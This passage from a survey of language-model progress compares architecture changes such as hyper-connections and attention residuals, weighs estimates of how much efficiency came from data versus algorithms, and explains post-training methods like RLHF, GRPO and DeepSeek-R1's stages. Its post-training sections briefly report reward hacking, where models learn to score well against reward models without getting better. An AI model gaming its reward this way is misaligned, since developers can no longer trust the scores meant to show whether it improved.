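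To fix this, they required the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the weight matrix to add up to 1. With two streams, for example, each new stream might be 90% of one old stream and 10% of the other. Since each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, mixing can't keep making the signal larger. The software rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, which comes close to meeting the condition exactly. The largest measured amplification fell to about 1.6.

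With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model beat one with ordinary connections on all eight tests. Its MMLU score rose from 59.0% to 63.4%, and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. The advantage in loss shrank only slightly as model size increased from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Hyper-connections add very little arithmetic, but they slow training by moving more data in and out of memory, which FLOP counts don't measure. DeepSeek calculated that four streams need about 11 times as much memory traffic for the residual connection as the ordinary design. The team made the design more practical by writing special GPU code and rearranging communication between chips, which reduced the overhead to 6.7% of training time.

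### Attention residuals

Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a method that replaces the running total with attention over layers. Each layer has a learned query vector w, which it compares with the outputs of all earlier layers:

**weight of layer i ∝ exp(w · norm(vᵢ))**

Here vᵢ is the output of layer i, and norm rescales it so that layers with large outputs don't dominate. Each layer receives the weighted average of the earlier outputs. A version that uses fewer resources groups the layers into about eight blocks and attends to the blocks.

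Moonshot compared the designs at five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters, using settings chosen to suit the baseline. The block version had a lower loss at every size, by 0.020 to 0.026. A single gap of this size could be due to chance, since a change of chips alone moved the loss of Zhao and colleagues' baseline by 0.015, but chance is a much less likely explanation for similar gaps at all five sizes. Moonshot calculated that the block version matched a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute.

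In a larger test, on a model with 48 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active, attention residuals matched or beat the baseline on all 15 benchmarks. The biggest gain was 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With only 198 questions, that is about 15 more correct answers and could be partly luck. Sebastian Raschka's explanatory article *Attention Residuals* describes the improvements as consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% when running the model.

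Others have found similar gains. Lialikova and colleagues tested the block version on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that it lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised the GSM8K score by 4.9 points. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) compares several such designs on small models, where attention residuals lowered the loss in almost every case after only 10 billion tokens of training. Model size and a short training run are therefore poor explanations for why Zhao and colleagues' loss was 13% above the baseline.

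Zhao and colleagues' implementation differs from Moonshot's in two ways. Moonshot warns that the query vectors must start at zero, so that each layer at first weighs all earlier outputs equally, but Zhao and colleagues started them at random values. They also divided each score by about 45, the square root of the vector's length in their model. The random start probably did little harm, because after the division the first scores are only around 0.02 and the weights are almost equal. The division may matter more, because it makes the weights respond much less to changes in the query. Zhao and colleagues also used the AdamW optimizer, while Moonshot's large test and the *Multi-Gate Residuals* experiments used Muon. None of these experiments isolates the cause.

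The conditions behind the conflicting results are easier to compare side by side:

| Design | Tested by | Model | Training tokens | Result against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections, four streams | ByteDance | 1 billion parameters | 500 billion | Loss 0.030 lower |
| Hyper-connections with constrained mixing | DeepSeek | 27 billion, mixture of experts | In proportion to model size | Loss 0.021 lower |
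| Two streams without mixing | Tencent | 1.2 billion | 23 billion | Task score 2.0 points lower |
| Attention residuals, block version | Moonshot | 194 to 528 million active, mixture of experts | 39 to 119 billion | Loss 0.020 to 0.026 lower |
| Attention residuals with scaled scores | Tencent | 1.2 billion | 23 billion | Loss 0.33 higher |

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot all tested their own designs, which gave them a reason to keep working until the results were good. This makes the independent tests of attention residuals valuable. Moonshot and Tencent also both found no benefit from DenseFormer, an older design that combines earlier layers using weights that stay the same for every input.

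### Does a failed transfer mean a change is unimportant?

Zhao and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate and other settings, because tuning each model separately would make it hard to tell whether the design or the tuning had helped. This tested whether a change works as a drop-in replacement, but a lab wants to know whether its engineers can make the change work. DeepSeek, for example, kept hyper-connections and fixed the instability. HybridNorm might also be stable at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate, but the Tencent team did not try one.

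Shared settings can also put some designs at a disadvantage. LayerScale multiplies each layer's output by adjustable numbers that start at 0.0001, so the layers contribute almost nothing at first. It scored 0.9 points below the baseline. Zhao and colleagues suggest the layers may have needed more than 23 billion tokens to catch up.

Most of the 19 changes had only one training run, so a modest effect in either direction could be noise. Some could hardly have had any effect. Softmax-Cap, for example, limits attention scores to between −50 and 50, but scores almost never reach those limits in texts of 1,024 tokens, so the modified model was nearly identical to the baseline. A change whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, could also look unimpressive at this size.

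The choice of which changes to test matters even more. Zhao and colleagues excluded linear attention and other alternatives to the Transformer, and did not test mixtures of experts. These are among the largest changes frontier developers have made. Narang and colleagues did test mixtures of experts and found that they helped.

The Tencent team also did not measure the cost of running a model. DeepSeek's latent attention would count as having no effect in a test that compares only task scores after equal training, because its main benefit is a smaller key-value cache.

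The baseline also included earlier successful changes, such as SwiGLU. Testing GeGLU therefore meant replacing one of the best performers in the 2021 tests with another that had done almost as well. As the standard design improves, a new change has to provide a gain beyond those from changes developers have already adopted.

A lab can tolerate a low success rate if failed tests use little compute. Each of the smaller Tencent runs took about 16 hours on eight chips, so all 26, including the repeats, used about 3,300 chip-hours, roughly 0.1% of what DeepSeek-V3's final run used, though on different hardware. If a lab found four changes that each gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, and the gains multiplied, it would need about 2.4 times less compute for the same performance. It would still have to test the changes together and at larger sizes, where each experiment uses more compute and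 where HybridNorm failed.

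## How much of the efficiency gain came from architecture, data and scale

Multiplying the gains from separate changes works only if each change helps as much alongside the others as it does alone, and as much in a large training run as in a small one. Often neither is true, so it is hard to say how much of the past decade's improvement came from architecture, data or scale, and published estimates differ widely.

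### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain can vary with the size of the training run. If method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and f(C) is the gain of method B over A, then:

**compute that B needs = C / f(C)**

Some changes give about the same gain at every scale. Others are scale-dependent, so their gain f changes with compute C. For example, if a hypothetical design has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, its gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is 2 × 2⁶ = 128, even if nobody has improved the design. Someone who compared each year's models with method A would still record rapid algorithmic progress as long as labs kept buying more compute.

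### The 22,000-fold estimate

The figure that most of this debate tries to explain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, more than half of them older designs such as LSTMs, and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper articles. They then took the Chinchilla formula for the loss and let parameters and training text become more effective every year:

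**L = A / (N × e^(a·t))^α + B / (D × e^(b·t))^β**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods stretch the parameters N and the tokens D. If b were 0.7, for example, one token would do the work of two a year later. (They left out the constant term of the original formula, which their data could not pin down.)

The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to about a 22,000-fold reduction. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied about 42% of the combined growth and additional compute about 58%. The 22,000-fold figure is calculated from 2014, although later papers usually quote it for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset.

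Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold extrapolation naive. No newer model in their data matches an older one while using even 10,000 times less compute. They also can't separate the effect of better training text from that of better use of the same text, so their estimate of "algorithmic" progress includes some progress in data.

Another weakness is the assumption that all models from the same date are equally efficient. If labs with better methods also train on different amounts of text, the fit will misjudge how much the text itself helps. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines this problem. The estimated rate of progress is a fitted number divided by the return on additional data, so underestimating that return inflates the rate. The fitted return looks much too small compared with experiments that hold the method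 fixed. A rough correction makes progress about nine times slower, so that compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months. The size of this change shows that the data only weakly constrain the estimate.

Newer estimates based on benchmark scores instead of loss also have wide ranges. Epoch AI puts the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) at sixfold a year, with ranges across model families from twofold to 50-fold. The dataset contained too few suitable models to check whether the gains depended on scale.

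### Ablations that explain less than a tenfold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the effect of individual changes experimentally. They replaced one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

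| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the 2017 kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | less than 1.05 |

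The changes produced a smaller efficiency gain together than their separate gains would predict. The MIT-led team built a "retro" Transformer by returning four components to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the team measured 1.33 times. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

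Their explanation is that components suit each other. An old component works worse alongside new ones than alongside those it was originally used with, so swapping one at a time exaggerates the value of each new component. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because it depends on the method. Curves fitted to many training runs give 1.33 and 7.9, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. All four results are below the products.

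Some improvements are hard to test in such small models. For these, the team used estimates from the literature: about 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these estimates by 7.9 gives a total of 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor in scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

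**LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067**

**Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093**

The 1.9 is the assumed loss of a perfect model. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's compute advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the advantage about 1.9 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77 times.

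The curves for the modern and retro Transformers are almost parallel, so the team treats the changes after 2017 as independent of scale. The combined gain from these changes is small anyway, and on the fitted curves it would rise only from a factor of about 1.2 at 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 2 at the compute budgets of 2023.

The gain from moving to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text also grows with scale. The team assumed Chinchilla's formula was correct and calculated, without running experiments, how much compute a developer would use by following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. The developer would use about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 11 times at GPT-3's compute. However, developers did not follow the advice exactly. It would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and for GPT-3's actual proportions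 the same formula gives a ratio of only about 3.

For a typical notable model of 2023, which they take to use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Step | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

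The two scale-dependent steps account for 3.12 (2.55 + 0.57) of the 3.53 orders of magnitude, or 88%. The rest is a factor of 2.6, most of which is the factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

Several discussions quote larger numbers from an earlier version of this paper. That version estimated the reconstructed gain for 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025. The change between versions is a fair indication of how sensitive the method is. In the current version, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

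The share credited to the Transformer also depends heavily on the method. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer, about a fifth of the total on a log scale, because their statistical model assumes that it cuts the loss by the same proportion at every scale. That leaves little room for its advantage to grow. The experiments contradict this assumption over the range they cover, but the 352-fold estimate lies far outside that range. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that the LSTM runs stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

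Other details of the setup could bias the result in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. But every training text was only 128 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of long texts, so these experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage.

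If the advantage really does grow with compute, the efficiency gain cannot be cleanly divided between architecture and scale. The same set of changes gives a gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at the budgets of 2023. The extra compute would have improved models much less without the Transformer, which would itself have been a useful but modest improvement if compute had not grown.

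The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the design. The lab's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A reader who sees only the 63% figure might wrongly attribute the growth to new discoveries each year.

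### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

None of these experiments varied the training data. Beren Millidge, who bases his case for data mainly on his experience in the field, had suggested in 2025 training an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He expected the dataset to matter more than the architecture.

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, which included the architecture, optimizer and other settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to Olmo 2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-linked web pages used to train GPT-2, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model.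 They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and some at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size each time.

A model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, so losses on different datasets are not comparable. Patel and Han therefore used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. In logarithms:

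**data share = log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) = 1.08 / 1.65 ≈ 66%**

That leaves 34% for the recipe. If the gains multiplied, changing both together would give a 44-fold gain (12.0 × 3.7). But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years (1.57⁶). Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year gives a six-year total of about 11 to 20, so noise in the joint measurement alone doesn't explain the difference.

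With the newer data alone, a model needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old score at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of about 12 times. Adding the newer recipe raises the gain to 15, a further factor of only 1.25. This is probably because the recipe is then applied to a smaller model, where it may be worth less. Very small models score close to chance on many tests whatever their design.

Data gets the larger share of the gain whichever improvement is credited first, but the size of that share depends on the order. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, crediting data first gives it log 12 / log 15, or 92% of the joint gain. Crediting the recipe first leaves data with 52%. The average is 72%.

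Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. This is compatible with a joint gain of 15, because effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute, and the remaining 12% of the variation can include a large interaction between the newest recipe and the newest data.

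The result also depends on the tests used. The Pile, a public dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding test might have ranked the datasets differently. Tuning is the main uncertainty in the comparison of recipes. Olmo 2, the newest recipe, came with published learning rates for small models, while Patel and Han had to find suitable rates for the others themselves. This could have made Olmo 2 look better than it is.

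The findings contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which makes up 72% of the MIT reconstruction. It also leaves out the Chinchilla correction, because every run used the best balance of parameters and text. Both experiments found modest gains from other changes to the model. One plausible reading is that architecture made one very large contribution in 2017, and that data has since done more than public changes to the model, at least in small models.

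### How far the evidence supports the case for data

Millidge argues more broadly that forecasters split progress into compute and "algorithms", and attribute everything compute can't explain to algorithms. He thinks much of that remainder belongs in a third category, data. Labs have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on text designed for the tasks they want models to do, which Millidge compares to coaching a child for an exam from birth. He thinks a model the size of GPT-4 would do much worse on every benchmark if it were trained on data like GPT-3's. No lab has released such a model, so nobody outside the labs can check his prediction.

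Ho also thinks most of the gain came from data, but has more reservations. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are similar models almost six years apart, yet at his best guess of a tenfold gain a year, the later one should be a million times as efficient. Its mixture of experts and new attention mechanism hardly seem enough to explain that. Synthetic text and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, could explain more. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

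Distillation partly shifts compute rather than saving it, though, because the 3% leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so he is not convinced that distillation explains enough of it. He thinks scale-dependent changes are the other important part of the explanation.

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that training on worked mathematics problems or expert answers can't be the main explanation for the 22,000-fold estimate, even if it explains much of the improvement users notice. The estimate is based on how well models predict fixed texts, mostly from Wikipedia, and this kind of training may greatly improve a model's test scores while hardly improving those predictions.

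This seems right for specialised data but is less clear for general cleaning, which could help a model predict any well-written text. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they measured were reductions in the amount of data needed. Ho puts little weight on that finding, because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it.

Some readers had also drawn conclusions about data from the gap that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. One took the paper as support for Millidge. Another pointed out that a naive reading of the gap would cap data's contribution at about threefold, based on the version available then. Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, or that its results explain improvements in capability more generally. Neither inference holds, because the accounting is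 in units of loss, so the gap could come from data, tokenizers, many small changes or an error in the exponents, and a dataset that greatly improves a model's coding may not show up at all.

Byrnes agrees that data matters for capabilities, and also thinks changes to the model have added little since the Transformer: less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests a breakdown:

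**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600**

Leaving hardware aside, data accounts for 45% of this on a logarithmic scale and learning algorithms for 35%. But Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, chose the factors to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his view is compatible with the price.

Byrnes's readers pointed out that the estimate of less than tenfold rests largely on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only a handful of changes, all from before mid-2023. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many others, including latent attention, much sparser mixtures of experts and the Muon optimizer. One reader also compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and none of the three used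 distillation or synthetic data. The reader saw this as evidence for DeepMind's methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset held about 20 times as much text from books. Because both the methods and the data differed, we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible.

### Whether the results hold at frontier scale

Llama 3 used about four million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, so the ranking of data and architecture could change at that scale.

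Some evidence suggests that the choice of data still matters in much larger runs. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each from different datasets, which takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's maximum. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with Nvidia's own filtered and partly rewritten web text, 57.0 with a dataset called DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. The seven-point spread is larger than the gain from Canon layers, the new architectural component that the paper is about. This compares data with only one architectural component, but the choice of data made a large difference even though all three datasets are modern and carefully filtered.

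Strict data filtering probably helps less at larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes tests on models that learn from captioned images. In short training runs, keeping the best 10 to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In runs 20 times as long, the order reversed because models trained on the smallest selection repeated the same examples too often. Forethought reports a stronger claim from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

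Patel and Han give a similar reason for caution about their own result. Useless text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one, which can absorb more of everything. Meta's experience with Llama 3 fits this, since practice problems greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model.

Small experiments may undervalue architecture because some gains grow with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examined several well-known changes and found that those with the largest effects tended to need large amounts of compute, and that all of these altered attention. Mixtures of experts may also help more at scale. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.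 In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800, within a factor of two of the figure it was meant to explain.

Patel and Han go further and argue that compute-equivalent gain is the wrong way to value much of the work on models. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable. Without better-placed normalisation, a very large run may diverge, and without more efficient attention, long texts may not fit in memory. Small experiments run into neither problem, so they show almost no benefit from the solutions. Small experiments can also overstate a method's value. HybridNorm, for example, helped at 1.2 billion parameters but diverged at 3 billion.

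Infrastructure barely shows up in these calculations because FLOP counts don't measure how quickly chips do the work. Meta's chips ran no closer to their peak speed when training Llama 3 than Google's had when training PaLM two years earlier. Byrnes argues that even keeping utilisation steady takes constant effort, since faster chips and larger clusters are harder to keep busy. To outside observers, years of such engineering look like growth in compute rather than algorithmic progress.

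Small-scale comparisons therefore probably overstate the value of filtering and understate the value of architecture and infrastructure. They also exclude some of the data work that labs spend most on. Nearly all of Patel and Han's datasets are selections from the same public web archive, so the 12-fold gain includes little from synthetic text and nothing from private collections or experts paid to write new material. The net effect of these omissions at the frontier is unknown.

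Scale-dependence has a further consequence for how quickly methods can improve if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with a simple formula:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 100 adds nothing until T grows as well. The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' finding as conclusive, but the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are too small to justify that. If the finding does hold, the most valuable ideas may look unremarkable in any experiment that researchers with little compute can run.

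Most of these estimates also cover only pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and neither the MIT reconstruction nor Patel and Han's experiment includes that gain. Ho notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent architecture does. For reinforcement learning, though, data and method are harder to separate, because problems with checkable answers were of little use for training until labs had a method that could learn from them.

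## Post-training: how it works and what experiments show it adds

Post-training is easier to study than pre-training in one respect, because researchers can compare a base model with a further-trained version that has the same architecture and pre-training data.

### Imitation and human comparisons

If someone gives a pre-trained model a question, it may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that answers:

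1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then made high-scoring answers more likely.

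Only differences between scores matter in a typical reward model, which developers fit so that:

**chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

With a lead of 2 points, for example, people should prefer answer A about 88% of the time. The scores only approximate the contractors' judgement, and the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A model trained against the scores for too long can learn to write answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model that step 1 produced.

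The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has the same architecture but 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's input included examples. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the larger InstructGPT together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

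This was a large improvement in how useful people found the model, on prompts mostly from OpenAI's customers. The small model didn't necessarily know as much as the large one. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard tests, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text back in. The choice of examples also mattered. When OpenAI instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, the resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons against the model from step 1, while InstructGPT won 73%.

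### Verifiable rewards and group-relative scoring

In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. DeepSeek used such checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had found that models exploit reward models during long training. In one of its runs with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

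A checker gives one reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. To learn from it, the algorithm needs to know whether the answer was better than expected. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from each position in the text. This is especially hard for long reasoning, in which the model may later reverse what it wrote. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with each other:

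**score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation**

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47, and the model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the multiples of 15 twice | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Counts correctly | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Counts only the multiples of 3 | 33 | 0 | −0.58 |
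| Counts only the multiples of 5 | 20 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. If the model later gets three of four attempts right, each correct one scores +0.58 and the mistake scores −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

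GRPO scores whole answers, so it reinforces a bad step in an answer that happens to end correctly. Like PPO, it limits how much a single update can change the probability of each token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often generate far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because it scores each answer only against the others for that prompt. DeepSeek used 16 answers per prompt.

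### What reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek's base model

DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on example answers. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Over the course of training, the answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

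The base model is a weak point of comparison because nobody had trained it to answer questions. The finished chat version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%, so the gain over ordinary post-training was closer to a doubling than to the fivefold increase in the headline figures. Memorisation could also have raised the score, since AIME 2024 took place before the pre-training data cut-off. But the model scored 88.1% on problems from a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

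This model, R1-Zero, was awkward to use. It mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in four further stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand long answers, mostly R1-Zero's correct ones in a more readable style.
2. Apply reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a small reward for keeping to one language.
3. Return to the base model and fine-tune it on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 are reasoning answers, sampled from the stage 2 model and filtered for correctness, and the rest cover writing, factual questions and other tasks.
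4. Apply reinforcement learning again, with checkers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Aider (code editing) | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
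| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

Compared with R1-Zero, the final model gained only 2 points in competition mathematics and lost 4 in science, but became far better at editing code and handling general requests. Stage 3 took the base model to 78.1% on AIME by imitation alone, because reinforcement learning had already produced good answers to imitate. The gain from stage 3's data is therefore largely the same gain that R1-Zero got from its training method.

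### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for something like the scaling laws of pre-training. The team, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

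**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is compute, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60, M is 2,000 chip-hours and B is 2, the pass rate is 0.45 after 2,000 chip-hours, 0.54 after 4,000 and 0.58 after 8,000. The next 8,000 add only about 0.01.

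The team first changed one choice at a time in a recipe similar to GRPO. The loss function and numerical precision affected the ceiling most. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Higher precision in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, although both looked worse early in training. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

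The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 chip-hours per test. Most of these variants reached about the same ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Whether a choice changes the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, much as Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of a Transformer component depends on the others.

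In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This can help a lab decide whether to continue a run, but it is only a twofold extrapolation. The performance ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of problems. The larger model had a much higher ceiling than the smaller one and matched its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

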